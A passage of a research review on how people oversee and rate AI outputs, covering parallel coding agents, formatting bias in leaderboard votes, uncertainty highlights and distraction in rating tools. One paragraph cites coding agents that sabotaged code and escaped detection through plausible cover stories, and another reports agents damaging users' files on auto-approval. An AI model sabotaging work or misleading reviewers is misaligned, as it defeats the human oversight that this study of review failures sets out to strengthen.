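A person waiting on one agent can use the time to run a second, but both agents may then need that person's help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is available only some of the time and can answer at most one question per period. If one agent asks something it could have worked out itself, another agent that needs an answer may have to wait.

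In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents, most often three at once. The signals these developers missed most consistently were errors and requests for clarification. The researchers then built a tool that plans which tasks can run at the same time, records what each agent does and shows every agent's status on one dashboard. Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six small coding tasks, one set with the tool and one without.

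With the tool, participants completed an average of 5.7 tasks, compared with 4.2 without it, and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. On seven-point scales, their ratings of how much effort it took to track agents fell from 4.6 to 2.8, and their ratings of how aware they were that an agent had finished or needed help rose from 3.6 to 6.2. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

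Long and colleagues confirmed that completed tasks corresponded to real changes in the code, but they did not require participants to review the code in either condition. The experiment therefore shows that people got more done with the tool, but not whether they missed fewer defects. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine of the 16 participants saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

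The dashboard may have removed some chances to notice mistakes. Two participants said checking each agent by hand normally made them reconstruct what it was doing, which refreshed their memory. Another said they were less inclined to ask follow-up questions and inspect the work deeply when using the dashboard.

### Lost attention, trust and skill

These studies show that people miss many errors even without irrelevant visual distractions, but none of them added such distractions and measured whether overseers missed more. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each silent-defect task, and their counts account for all 43 unresolved defects.

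| How far the checking got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Lost attention can't easily explain the last four cases, because these people had already noticed the problem. Skill probably mattered more. Self-rated beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. The five people who had evidence in front of them and didn't recognise it may have read it carelessly or not understood it.

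The 29 cases with only automatic or general checks are harder to interpret. One participant saw the checks pass and "assumed the solution was correct", which suggests misplaced trust. Another made less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But a distracted person might also rely on shallow checks, since designing a specific test means keeping the requirements in mind. Shallow checking can therefore cause a miss without any distraction, or it can itself result from distraction.

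People's comments sometimes show that they noticed a problem. One user of Magentic-UI saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. The researchers attributed 67% of the failures to minimal code review, 22% to plausible cover stories and 11% to trust built up through routine use.

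*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people who keep approving an agent's actions may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, agents' actions went through on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. Removing distractions from the screen wouldn't have given these users the information they needed.

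## Formatting, highlights and warnings that draw the eye

Raters can learn to ignore a banner, but not bold type in an answer, because the bold words are part of what they have to judge. The same is true of colours and warnings that a rating tool adds to the answer. These features can help raters find errors or distract them from errors, depending largely on whether they draw attention to the parts that need checking.

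### Formatting and votes

Much of the evidence on formatting comes from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared the winning and losing answers in about 50,000 of these votes. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Voters also tended to prefer answers with bold type, lists and exclamation marks, but not those with emojis or links. *Style Over Substance* (2023), an earlier experiment, also found that people favoured longer answers, though experts did so less than crowd workers.

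Votes like these can't show that formatting makes people prefer an answer, because better models may also format their answers more. Zhang and colleagues therefore made pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, such as bold type, but they showed the pairs to AI judges instead of people. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time, with each tie counted as half a win.

Leaderboards try to separate style from content statistically. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula that turns votes into rankings. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

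P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γx))

where β is each model's strength, x is the difference in some style feature between the two answers, and γ is how strongly that feature predicts votes. For length, x is the difference divided by the total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Length turned out to matter most, and headings, bold type and lists much less. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

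Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the adjustment to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so in August 2025 the company stopped applying the adjustment to its search ranking by default.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes from people who were already chatting with a model when the software offered them a second answer to compare. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, but 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly Arena votes favored different traits. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and wordiness 0.16, compared with 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.08 for bold and italic type.

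Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. After they adjusted for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. When they also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the increase in odds fell to 11%, or a 53% chance.

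Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The adjusted ranking did not agree better with tests of what the models can do, as it should have if formatting were purely a source of bias. Across 38 models, the ranking's correlation with a broad index of capabilities was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after the formatting adjustment and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that the adjustment made the ranking more accurate. Good formatting may be part of what makes an answer good, or models that format well may also be better in other ways.

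Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, came closer to separating format from quality. They had an AI model score the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10 in about 115,000 Arena votes. They estimated that, between two equally accurate answers, an average user would choose one that was a standard deviation longer 60% of the time, and one with a standard deviation more bold type 51.5% of the time. When two answers were equally long, one that scored 10 for accuracy would win 57% of the time against one that scored 7.

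The two 2026 studies roughly agree about the effect of bold type but not about the effect of length, for which the French estimate corresponds to only a 52% chance of winning. One reason is that Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for vocabulary measures that change with length, and these absorbed part of the effect of length.

Averages also hide disagreement between people. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of users dislike emojis, 42% prefer an answer without a table and 9% prefer shorter answers. By the same calculation, about 41% prefer less bold type. A company that trains a model on pooled votes may therefore add formatting that many of its users don't want.

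Preferring a clear layout is legitimate when a company asks raters which answer people like better, but it is an error when the company asks which answer is more accurate. Raters may answer one question when asked the other, particularly when checking facts takes a lot of work. In *Style Over Substance*, crowd workers gave similar scores to several models whose answers contained factual errors, which suggested that the workers had not checked the facts adequately.

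### Why formatting might win votes

Bold words may attract the eye, and if the gaze model of choice is right, looking at an answer for longer could make people more likely to choose it when the decision is close. Formatting may also make an answer easier to follow, or people may see a long, well-organised answer as a sign that the AI put more work into it.

There is only a little evidence that conspicuous elements in a text change how people read it. *Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading* (2026) tracked the eyes of six people as they read text with small graphics set among the words. One reader's eye movements clustered around the graphics and numbers. Vertical eye movements, a rough sign of rereading, increased with graphics for three readers and decreased for the other three. Chang and colleagues found that even the position of an answer on the screen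 changed where people looked. People concentrated on the opening words when the answer was on the right, and looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few when it was on the left.

There is much more evidence that formatting can help readers, although it comes from education. Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and pointers improved learning and made it feel less demanding. The students were trying to learn the material, whereas a rater chooses between two answers and may not need to remember either.

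Scale AI's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. This is the most telling result about perceived effort, because a delay doesn't make the text more conspicuous or easier to read. Scale AI suggests that users may take the wait as a sign that the model is thinking harder, but acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the preference.

On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold type went with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but 7% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. Zilinskas and colleagues think people may rely on visible structure when they have little else to judge a model by. This could be because structure makes a response easier to read or because it gives an impression of effort. But people chose whether to continue a conversation, so those who did may have differed in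 other ways, such as having harder questions.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing people the same answer with bold type on its main points, on unimportant words, or nowhere. If bold type helps by making answers easier to read, only the version with bold main points should improve understanding and win more votes. If it works by attracting the eye, both bold versions should hold people's gaze longer and win more votes. Researchers could also tell half the participants that the website adds bold type to every answer automatically. If bold type wins votes by suggesting effort, its advantage should shrink for that half, even if they look at the bold words just as long.

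Researchers could test whether formatting also affects accuracy by planting errors in AI outputs. If bold type draws attention away from the rest of the text, people should catch more errors in bold passages, but fewer in the plain text around them, than they would if nothing were bold.

Two studies that randomised or controlled the presentation suggest that people don't respond to every surface feature. Chang and colleagues told models at random to answer in bullet points, and information about when they did so didn't help a program predict which answers people preferred. This is weak evidence, since the program predicted only 64% of choices correctly even with detailed records of gaze and mouse movements. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), people rated identical answers with and without added markers, including appeals to authority or popular opinion. The markers changed average ratings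 by less than 0.3 points. The experiment didn't test bold type or lists, which readers are more likely to find useful than a vague endorsement.

### Colours that mark uncertain labels

A tool can also make parts of an output conspicuous on purpose. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 120 people each corrected the boxes an AI model had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in 15 images of street scenes. Half of the participants saw boxes with coloured borders, from blue where the model was confident of the box's position to red where it was uncertain.

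The researchers measured quality by *intersection over union*, the area where a person's box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 100%. People who saw the colours averaged 88.98%, compared with 88.28% for the others. They were also 7.2% faster, taking 24.76 seconds per image instead of 26.69.

The gain from the colours looks larger when compared with how much people improved the boxes without them. The model's own boxes scored 86.9%, and people raised that by about 1.4 points without the colours and about 2.1 points with them. Still, the colours removed only about 6% of the error that remained when people worked without them.

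The result is also less certain than the main figures suggest. The researchers tested only for an improvement, which makes it easier to find one. In an analysis that allowed for a change in either direction, the gain in quality remained statistically significant but the gain in speed did not. After adjustment for how good the model's boxes were initially, the gain in quality was 0.40 points and could have been due to chance. The evidence was stronger for medium and difficult images, where the adjusted gain was 0.55 points. On easy images the colours made no clear difference, probably because people could see without help which boxes were wrong.

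Colours led people to edit uncertain boxes more often and confident ones less often. Without them, people tended to adjust boxes that were already well placed and leave uncertain ones alone. The colours save time when the model's confidence reliably indicates its errors. When the model is confident about a wrong box, the blue border encourages people to skip the box that most needs correcting.

### Marks in the wrong place

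Radiologists have dealt with this problem for longer than AI raters have. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on medical images, and people can rely on the marks too much. In all three experiments in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people searching mammograms for a cancerous mass missed more cancers and raised more false alarms when the software's mark was wrong.

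Warning people about the software helped only partly. A mild warning did little. Explicitly telling people not to use the marks reduced both false alarms and missed cancers on images with wrong marks, but when cancers were rarer, it reduced only false alarms. People apparently can't fully ignore a mark even when told to.

Telling people more about the software may not help either. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* describes an experiment with 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. The experiment varied how accurate the software's marks were and whether people knew their accuracy. The main conclusion, as the title states, is that telling people the accuracy can make their decisions worse.

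It is less clear how tools should display marks. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested two ways of showing them and compared each with unaided search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that they did not compare the two displays with each other. It suggests that using marks interactively may help when cancers are rare, but notes that earlier work had not tested this directly.

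Highlights in AI-written text seem to cause similar problems. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that linked steps in an AI's reasoning to the facts in the question. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers, with at most two minutes for each. Highlights cut checking time by nearly a quarter, to about 47 seconds, but also made students more likely to accept answers, including wrong ones. In signal detection terms, students seem partly to have raised their criterion for rejecting an answer. If most answers are correct, this can raise the share of correct verdicts even though students accept more wrong answers.

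Those highlights pointed to supporting facts, so they also made the AI's answer look well founded. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared how people checked answers about a document when shown either passages that a search program had retrieved from it or an explanation written by an AI. Both made people faster than the document alone, but the AI explanations led them to rely more on the answers and made them worse at spotting wrong ones. The study concludes that retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the full document may make people more accurate on complex ones.

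Highlighting doubtful claims instead of supported ones carries a different risk. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating which parts of an answer a model is unsure about, warns that readers may assume the unmarked text has been checked when it hasn't. Many such methods look for claims that vary when the model answers the same question several times, so they don't highlight a false claim that the model repeats every time. The warning is based on argument rather than measurement, but the blue boxes in the street scenes show that people do give less attention to parts a tool presents as certain.

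### How many errors a cue helps people find

Whether a cue helps depends on how many flawed items it marks, how many sound items it marks by mistake, and how people treat the unmarked items. Suppose a reviewer has 100 items, 20 of them flawed, and catches 12 of the flawed ones (60%) when giving every item equal effort.

Now a tool marks some items. The reviewer has time for 32 careful checks, uses them only on marked items, and catches 85% of the flaws among those. The reviewer looks quickly at the rest and catches 40% of their flaws. The 85%, 60% and 40% are invented for the example, but a realistic tool might mark 80% of flawed items and 20% of sound ones. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) chose those rates for the boxes in their pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*.

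This cue marks 16 flawed items and 16 sound ones, so the reviewer can check every marked item carefully. The number of flaws found is

16 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.40 = 15.2

which is about three more than without the cue. Worse cues give different results.

| Cue | Flawed items marked | Sound items marked | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12.0 |
| Hit rate 80%, false-alarm rate 20% | 16 | 16 | 15.2 |
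| Hit rate 40%, false-alarm rate 20% | 8 | 16 | 11.6 |
| Hit rate 80%, false-alarm rate 60% | 16 | 48 | 11.6 |

With a hit rate of 40%, the cue leaves 12 flaws among items that get only a quick look. In general, let h be the cue's hit rate, u the share of flaws people catch unaided, and a and b the shares they catch among marked and unmarked items. As long as they have time to check everything the tool marks, the cue helps when

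h > (u − b) / (a − b)

In the example, the cue needs a hit rate of 0.20 / 0.45, or 44%. The more people neglect unmarked items, the better the cue has to be. If a quick look caught only 20% of flaws instead of 40%, the cue would need a hit rate of about 62%.

False alarms do harm by using up the reviewer's time. At a false-alarm rate of 60%, the tool marks 64 items and the reviewer can check only half of them carefully. If the reviewer chooses which marked items to check at random, the cue stops helping once its false-alarm rate passes 52%. People may also reject some of the sound items that the tool marks, as they did in the mammogram experiments, but this calculation doesn't count those errors.

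### Warnings that people stop noticing

When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate cue produces mostly false alarms. If only 5 of the 100 items are flawed, the cue that marks 80% of flawed items and 20% of sound ones will mark 4 flawed items and 19 sound ones. A reviewer who keeps checking the marked items carefully will find 3.8 flaws on average, compared with 3 without the cue. But a reviewer who gives up on the marks and still trusts unmarked items will give every item only a quick look and find 2.

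People may stop responding to repeated warnings because they learn, correctly, that most of them are false. They may also get used to the warning itself, so that it no longer attracts much attention even when it is accurate, which psychologists call *habituation*. More accurate warnings would restore trust, but they wouldn't necessarily make people notice a familiar red border again.

Distractors in laboratory experiments also lose some of their effect when they appear often. Drisdelle and colleagues found this even when the distractors' colour changed unpredictably, so changing a warning's colour from time to time may not be enough. However, people in these experiments had every reason to ignore the distractors, whereas a warning is occasionally useful. People may keep heeding warnings that are nearly always right and identify the problem, such as failed checks on an agent's code.

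The street-scene experiment lasted only about 20 minutes per person, so it can't show how long coloured borders remain effective. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues call for longer studies of how people adapt to the cues. Working labelers may see the same colours for weeks, and they could stop noticing the red boxes or learn to trust the blue ones too much.

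## What laboratory findings predict for rating tools, and how to test it

Designers of rating tools have to decide where to put timers, banners and messages, but hardly anyone has measured how these affect raters' accuracy. Laboratory results can guide designers only to the extent that the results apply to long texts, which depends on how rating differs from the experimental tasks.

### How rating differs from laboratory tasks

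The most obvious difference between laboratory tasks and rating is how long they take. People usually finish a trial of the additional singleton task in about a second. Volunteers in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) took an average of 148 seconds to judge a pair of charts at their own pace, and annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses. A delay of a few hundredths of a second hardly matters over several minutes, so distraction should do less harm in rating, though a longer task also leaves time for more distractions.

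Raters also read instead of searching for an odd shape. Lien and Ruthruff (2023) argue in *Shattering the Attentional Window* that odd-coloured objects capture attention mainly when people are looking for anything that stands out. Readers aren't looking for that, so a coloured logo should affect them less than it affects people in the singleton task. Reading protects less against pop-ups, because objects that appear suddenly capture attention even in difficult searches.

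Theeuwes describes an experiment by Born and colleagues in which distractors held attention longer when they resembled the target. A message is made of words, like the responses being rated, so it may hold a rater's attention longer than a logo would.

Most capture experiments include a target on every trial, but a rater checking for mistakes doesn't know whether there are any and has to decide when to stop looking. In *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by asking 40 people to look for a vertical blue line among tilted ones. The vertical line was present on half of the trials. On a separately chosen half, one of the tilted lines was red and four times as large as the others, and it appeared a tenth of a second late.

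The red line slowed people down by 47 milliseconds when the vertical line was present, as usual, but made them give up 76 milliseconds sooner when it was absent. With the red line on the screen, they also missed 6.5% of the vertical lines instead of 4.2%, while false alarms stayed at about 1%. These averages imply that sensitivity (d′) fell from 4.05 to 3.88 and the criterion (c) rose from 0.30 to 0.43, so people mainly became more willing to report that the vertical line was absent.

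Participants looked at the red line less often than at ordinary lines, so not looking at a distractor didn't prevent the misses. If the same thing happens when people check text, distraction could make raters both faster and less accurate. The difference between the laboratory and rating work should increase the harm, particularly for overseers, who mostly check outputs that contain no errors.

Experimenters usually tell people to respond as fast as possible, or remove the display before they can look again. Raters can often re-read a passage they took in badly, which should reduce the harm from distraction. But they can also leave the page, which few laboratory participants can do, and this can increase the harm.

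A message about pay should harm a rater's accuracy more than a red circle would, because pay matters to the rater and the circle has no meaning for the people who see it. Fortune's *Your cell phone is killing your productivity* (2015) describes an experiment in which people did a demanding task with their own phones nearby. Those whose phones signalled a call were three times as likely to make mistakes, even if they didn't answer, and notifications also led to more rapid guesses. The article doesn't give the error rates, so the absolute increase could be small.

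In *Suppressive Control of Incentive Salience in Real-World Human Vision*, participants searched photographs for cars, trees or people. The experimenters had linked one of these categories to money, and participants were slower and less accurate when an irrelevant object belonged to it. Brain recordings suggested that they had suppressed the object almost immediately instead of attending to it. An icon that signals paid work might therefore make raters slower and less accurate even if they never look at it.

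As raters get used to their tools over weeks, anything that stays the same should do less harm. Frequent distractors interfere less, and *Within-trial and across-trial distractor rejection mechanisms* notes that distractors in their usual place do too. *Contextual and Temporal Constraints for Attentional Capture* argues that such learning may help people cope with distraction outside the laboratory, but may also cause errors when the learned patterns no longer hold. A redesign that moves every panel could make raters more distractible for a while.

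The effect of the room where raters work is the hardest to predict. *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments* (2026) cites a study in which crowd workers moved the mouse faster than laboratory participants and made more errors. Raters who already hurry have less opportunity to recover from a distraction. But a banner may do little additional harm if a television is already on. Early quitting doesn't seem to depend on the room, because Moher first found it in an online experiment with 75 people and it later reappeared in the laboratory.

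### Evidence from natural scenes

Experiments with photographs help show which laboratory effects also occur in more realistic displays. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, explains that researchers prefer artificial shapes partly because people's lifelong knowledge of objects complicates their responses to real scenes. Raters have similar knowledge of the familiar icons that fill their screens.

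In *Attention deployment in natural scenes*, Walper, Bendixen and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a small striped patch on grey photographs of outdoor scenes or on visual noise. The noise had the same overall pattern of contrast as the photographs but no recognisable structure. People were 35 milliseconds slower on the photographs in one experiment and 22 milliseconds slower in another, with 20 participants in each. They answered correctly about 97% of the time on both backgrounds.

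These delays are about as long as those in the simplest version of the singleton task, so a more realistic background doesn't necessarily cause longer delays. In one experiment, the two halves of the screen sometimes had different backgrounds. A photograph on the half without the patch slowed people by only about 5 milliseconds, which suggests that a busy background away from the text may do little harm. Textures without recognisable objects slowed people as much as the photographs did, so the delay came from visual complexity rather than from thinking about the scene.

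Sudden changes have clearer effects. In *Salient object changes influence overt attentional prioritization and object-based targeting* (Anderson and Donk, 2017), 24 people studied photographs for a memory test. After two to four seconds, one object became brighter or darker. If the change came while their eyes were still, people looked at the object more often than when nothing changed, by 7 percentage points if it brightened and 10 if it darkened. If the change came during an eye movement, brightening added only 2 points and darkening added almost nothing. A badge that changes beside a response could attract a rater's eyes in the same way.

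Salience seems to matter most at the start of a search. Walter, Freeman and Bex (2024), in *Quantifying task-related gaze*, recorded people's eye movements as they searched 100 scenes for particular objects. Salience became a weaker predictor of where people looked with each successive fixation, while a location's relation in meaning to the search remained a steady predictor. During a two-minute comparison, permanent features of the page may therefore stop attracting attention within seconds, though each new pop-up could attract it again.

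*Attention in natural scenes* warns that even experiments with natural images predict gaze poorly when people move around, because what they are doing overrides how conspicuous things are. This matters less for predictions about raters, who sit in front of a screen as laboratory participants do. The larger problem is that judging an argument differs from looking at pictures, so experiments with photographs can't show whether their findings apply to it.

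Even short delays caused by distraction can have serious effects outside the laboratory. Shaikh and colleagues cite a study of roads where the authorities removed billboards and later restored them. Injury crashes fell by 30 to 40% after the removal and rose by 40 to 50% after the billboards came back. Other changes on the roads could explain part of this. A driver may also have less than a second to react, while most raters can wait, so the comparison is more relevant to an overseer who has to stop an agent before it deletes a file.

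### How much time distraction takes

If a comparison takes 90 seconds and something on the screen captures the rater's attention 20 times, for 30 milliseconds each time, the total delay is 0.6 seconds, or 0.7% of the comparison. The delay per capture was 130 milliseconds when targets and distractors kept swapping features, which would add up to 2.6 seconds, or 3%. A rater who can take the extra time should lose almost no accuracy.

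The calculation changes if a glance sometimes leads the rater to do something else. Let n be the number of captures, t the delay from each, p the chance that a capture makes the rater leave the page, and L the length of the absence. The expected loss of time is

T = n(t + pL)

If one capture in 50 leads to an absence of 28 seconds, the average that Lascau and colleagues recorded, then

T = 20 × (0.03 + 0.02 × 28) = 11.8 seconds

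which is 13% of the comparison. Absences take up more time than the captures themselves as soon as more than about one capture in 930 leads to one. Tool designers should therefore worry less about how strongly a badge attracts the eye than about what a rater can do by clicking on it.

Lost time affects accuracy most directly when the rater can't make up for it. The two responses in a PreferRead item together averaged 272 words, or about 90 seconds of reading at three words per second. Suppose a timer allows exactly that long, and one short passage, equally likely to be anywhere in the two responses, shows which is better. Suppose also that the rater chooses correctly 80% of the time after reading that passage and guesses if they haven't read it.

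| Time lost | Words left unread | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80.0% |
| 0.6 seconds (20 captures) | 2 | 79.8% |
| 11.8 seconds (captures and occasional absences) | 35 | 76.1% |
| 28 seconds (one absence) | 84 | 70.7% |

Real raters already skip words and could skim faster near the end, so the losses from lost time should be smaller than calculated. But the calculation leaves out errors with other causes. A rater who stops checking early, or who forgets how two paragraphs fit together after an interruption, can make a mistake even with minutes left.

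### Predictions for five kinds of screen

The table gives predictions for working raters. The confidence levels are judgements about how well the evidence applies to them.

| Screen | Predicted effect | Main grounds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant static ornament, such as a logo or coloured border | Accuracy falls by less than 1 percentage point | People learn to ignore familiar distractors, and the delays are tiny | High |
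| Rare or moving objects near the text | Raters miss slightly more flaws, with little change in false alarms | Sudden objects capture attention in difficult searches, and salient ones make people stop searching early | Moderate |
| Pop-ups that need a decision | Accuracy falls, mostly on items that require connecting distant parts of a text | Deciding delays other decisions, and interruptions impair comprehension | Moderate to high |
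| A salient object beside one of two responses | Close choices shift slightly towards that side | People choosing between snacks tend to pick what they look at longer | Low |
| Any distraction above, under a tight time limit | The loss of accuracy is larger than without the limit | Raters have less time to re-read | Moderate |

Static ornament may be harmless. Stilwell and Anderson found that people looking for a specific shape responded 23 to 25 milliseconds faster when an odd-coloured distractor was on the screen, and made no more errors. Once people can rule out the coloured item, they have one fewer shape to consider. Ornament doesn't reduce what a rater has to read, so it probably won't speed up rating. The prediction that ornament is harmless applies only to objects that never change, so it doesn't cover an unread-message counter whose number goes up.

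The case against rare or moving objects is weaker than the one against pop-ups. Adults usually understood a text about as well with moving advertisements beside it as without them, though annoying advertisements made people label emails less accurately. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who check long texts for errors quit early. The effect might be weaker there, because a text has a natural stopping place at its end, unlike a scattering of lines.

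Pop-ups that need a decision may interfere with rating much as phone calls interfere with driving. Woodman reports that people in a simulator braked about 20% faster in an emergency when they weren't talking on a phone, and neither experience nor several days of practice reduced the interference. Raters may therefore not get much better at answering messages while they read. Passengers tend to stop talking when traffic gets heavy because they can see the road, but a person on the phone can't. Similarly, colleagues who message a rater can't see whether the rater is in the middle of a difficult comparison.

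Shen provides a rough measure of distraction's effect on reading. Across 124 experiments, distracted readers scored 0.64 standard deviations lower on comprehension tests (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.89). Instant messaging lowered scores by 0.30 standard deviations, which puts the average distracted reader at about the 38th percentile of undistracted readers. Television and music lowered scores the most, by 0.82 each.

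These averages are a weak basis for predictions about raters, because results varied widely between experiments and most participants read on paper. Shen's table also lists an effect of 0.21 for interruptions and 0.48 for noise, but these labels may have been swapped, since the numbers of experiments given for the two are reversed in the text. Messaging is the closest match to distraction in a rating tool, and its estimated effect is clearly below zero.

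Reviews disagree about the effect of time limits. Mason, Carretti and Ronconi (2024) cite Clinton-Lisell's 2021 review, which found that multitasking harms comprehension particularly when reading time is limited. Shen found a slightly smaller effect with a time limit (0.61 standard deviations) than without one (0.70), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Shen compared experiments that also differed in their texts, distractions and participants, and treated generous and tight limits the same. The argument that raters need time to repair their mistakes still seems sound, so moderate confidence is reasonable.

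The prediction about an object beside one response is the least certain because the evidence comes mostly from quick choices between foods. The effect could also reverse if raters are searching for mistakes.

### An experiment with distracted raters

Testing these predictions requires assigning raters at random to different screens and giving them items with known answers. The simplest version has four conditions, with the same items and the same pay in each:

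- **Plain page.** Nothing appears beside the text.
- **Irrelevant motion.** A small box slides into the margin at set points in the reading and slides out again. It contains nothing the rater needs.
- **Second task.** The same box appears at the same points, but with a short question that the rater has to answer while the text stays visible.
- **Interruption.** At the same points, a page of arithmetic covers the text for 15 seconds.

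Using the same box in two conditions separates the effect of movement from the effect of having to make a decision. The conditions also need to match in the number and timing of events. Otherwise, three interruptions could look worse than one moving box just because there are more of them.

Half of the raters in each condition could judge single responses, some with planted errors, and the other half could compare pairs. Researchers could then calculate sensitivity and criterion from the single responses, and bias towards one side of the screen from the pairs. Each half needs the full sample size worked out below. The computer should randomly choose which side shows the better response, as de Langis and colleagues did. Raters should be able to find some errors by reading one sentence and others only by connecting two paragraphs, because interruptions seem to impair the second kind of reading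 more.

Gold items matter because people's ordinary preferences are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. This rate would result if each choice matched a stable preference 80% of the time and the errors were independent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If researchers scored raters against labels that were only 80% accurate, a fall in true accuracy from 80% to 77% would be measured as a fall from 68% to 66.2%. Detecting it would take about 3.6 times as many judgements as with error-free labels.

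#### Sample size

A fall of 3 percentage points is a sensible target, because annoying advertisements lowered the accuracy of email labels by about that much. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, with the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, this gives 7.85 × 0.3371 / 0.0009, or about 2,940.

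Judgements by the same rater aren't independent, because some raters are more careful than others. If each rater makes m judgements and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the total has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so each condition needs

2,940 × 2.95 / 40 ≈ 217 raters

A test with four conditions needs 868 raters for each type of judgement. That is about seven times as many as Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues recruited for their experiment on coloured boxes, but fewer than Goldstein and colleagues hired to label emails.

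Doubling each rater's judgements to 80 reduces the number of raters needed only from 217 to 182. A correlation of 0.10 instead of 0.05 would raise it from 217 to about 360. Making three comparisons with the plain page, and requiring stronger evidence from each to allow for this, would raise it from 217 to about 290. A company with millions of labels might care about a loss of one percentage point, but detecting that would take nearly 1,900 raters per condition.

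Researchers could use far fewer raters by having each one work both with and without a distraction, because stable differences between people would cancel out. If distraction affected everyone equally, about 70 raters making 40 judgements on each screen would be enough for one comparison. But a rater who has just spent an hour with pop-ups may keep expecting them on the plain page, and distractors lose some of their effect with practice. Separate groups are therefore better for a first experiment.

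#### What to measure

The software should record the time raters spend on the text separately from time spent answering questions or doing arithmetic. Otherwise an interrupted rater will seem to have checked an item for longer than they did. Chang and colleagues recorded gaze and mouse positions about every 0.1 seconds, which is too coarse to time a 30-millisecond delay but enough to show when someone leaves the text.

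Researchers should also avoid excluding too much data. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) lists distraction by an overloaded annotation page as a widely reported problem, and describes excluding workers who agreed with experts on fewer than 30% of hidden test items. That makes sense for collecting good labels, but in a study of distraction it could remove the raters whom distraction harmed most. Deleting unusually long response times carries the same risk. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a condition and report how many people left each condition early.

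To test the prediction about time limits, researchers could run every condition both with and without a limit set near the median time on the plain page. They would need about twice as many raters in each group to detect a 3-point increase in the loss, because they would be comparing two differences instead of two averages.

Testing the prediction about salience requires a separate version of the experiment, with a moving object beside one response chosen at random. This version should include pairs of equally good responses as well as gold items. If the object raised that response's share of choices among equal pairs from 50% to 53%, about 2,180 independent choices would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 40 choices per rater and the same correlation as before, the test would need about 161 raters.

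### Results that would refute the predictions

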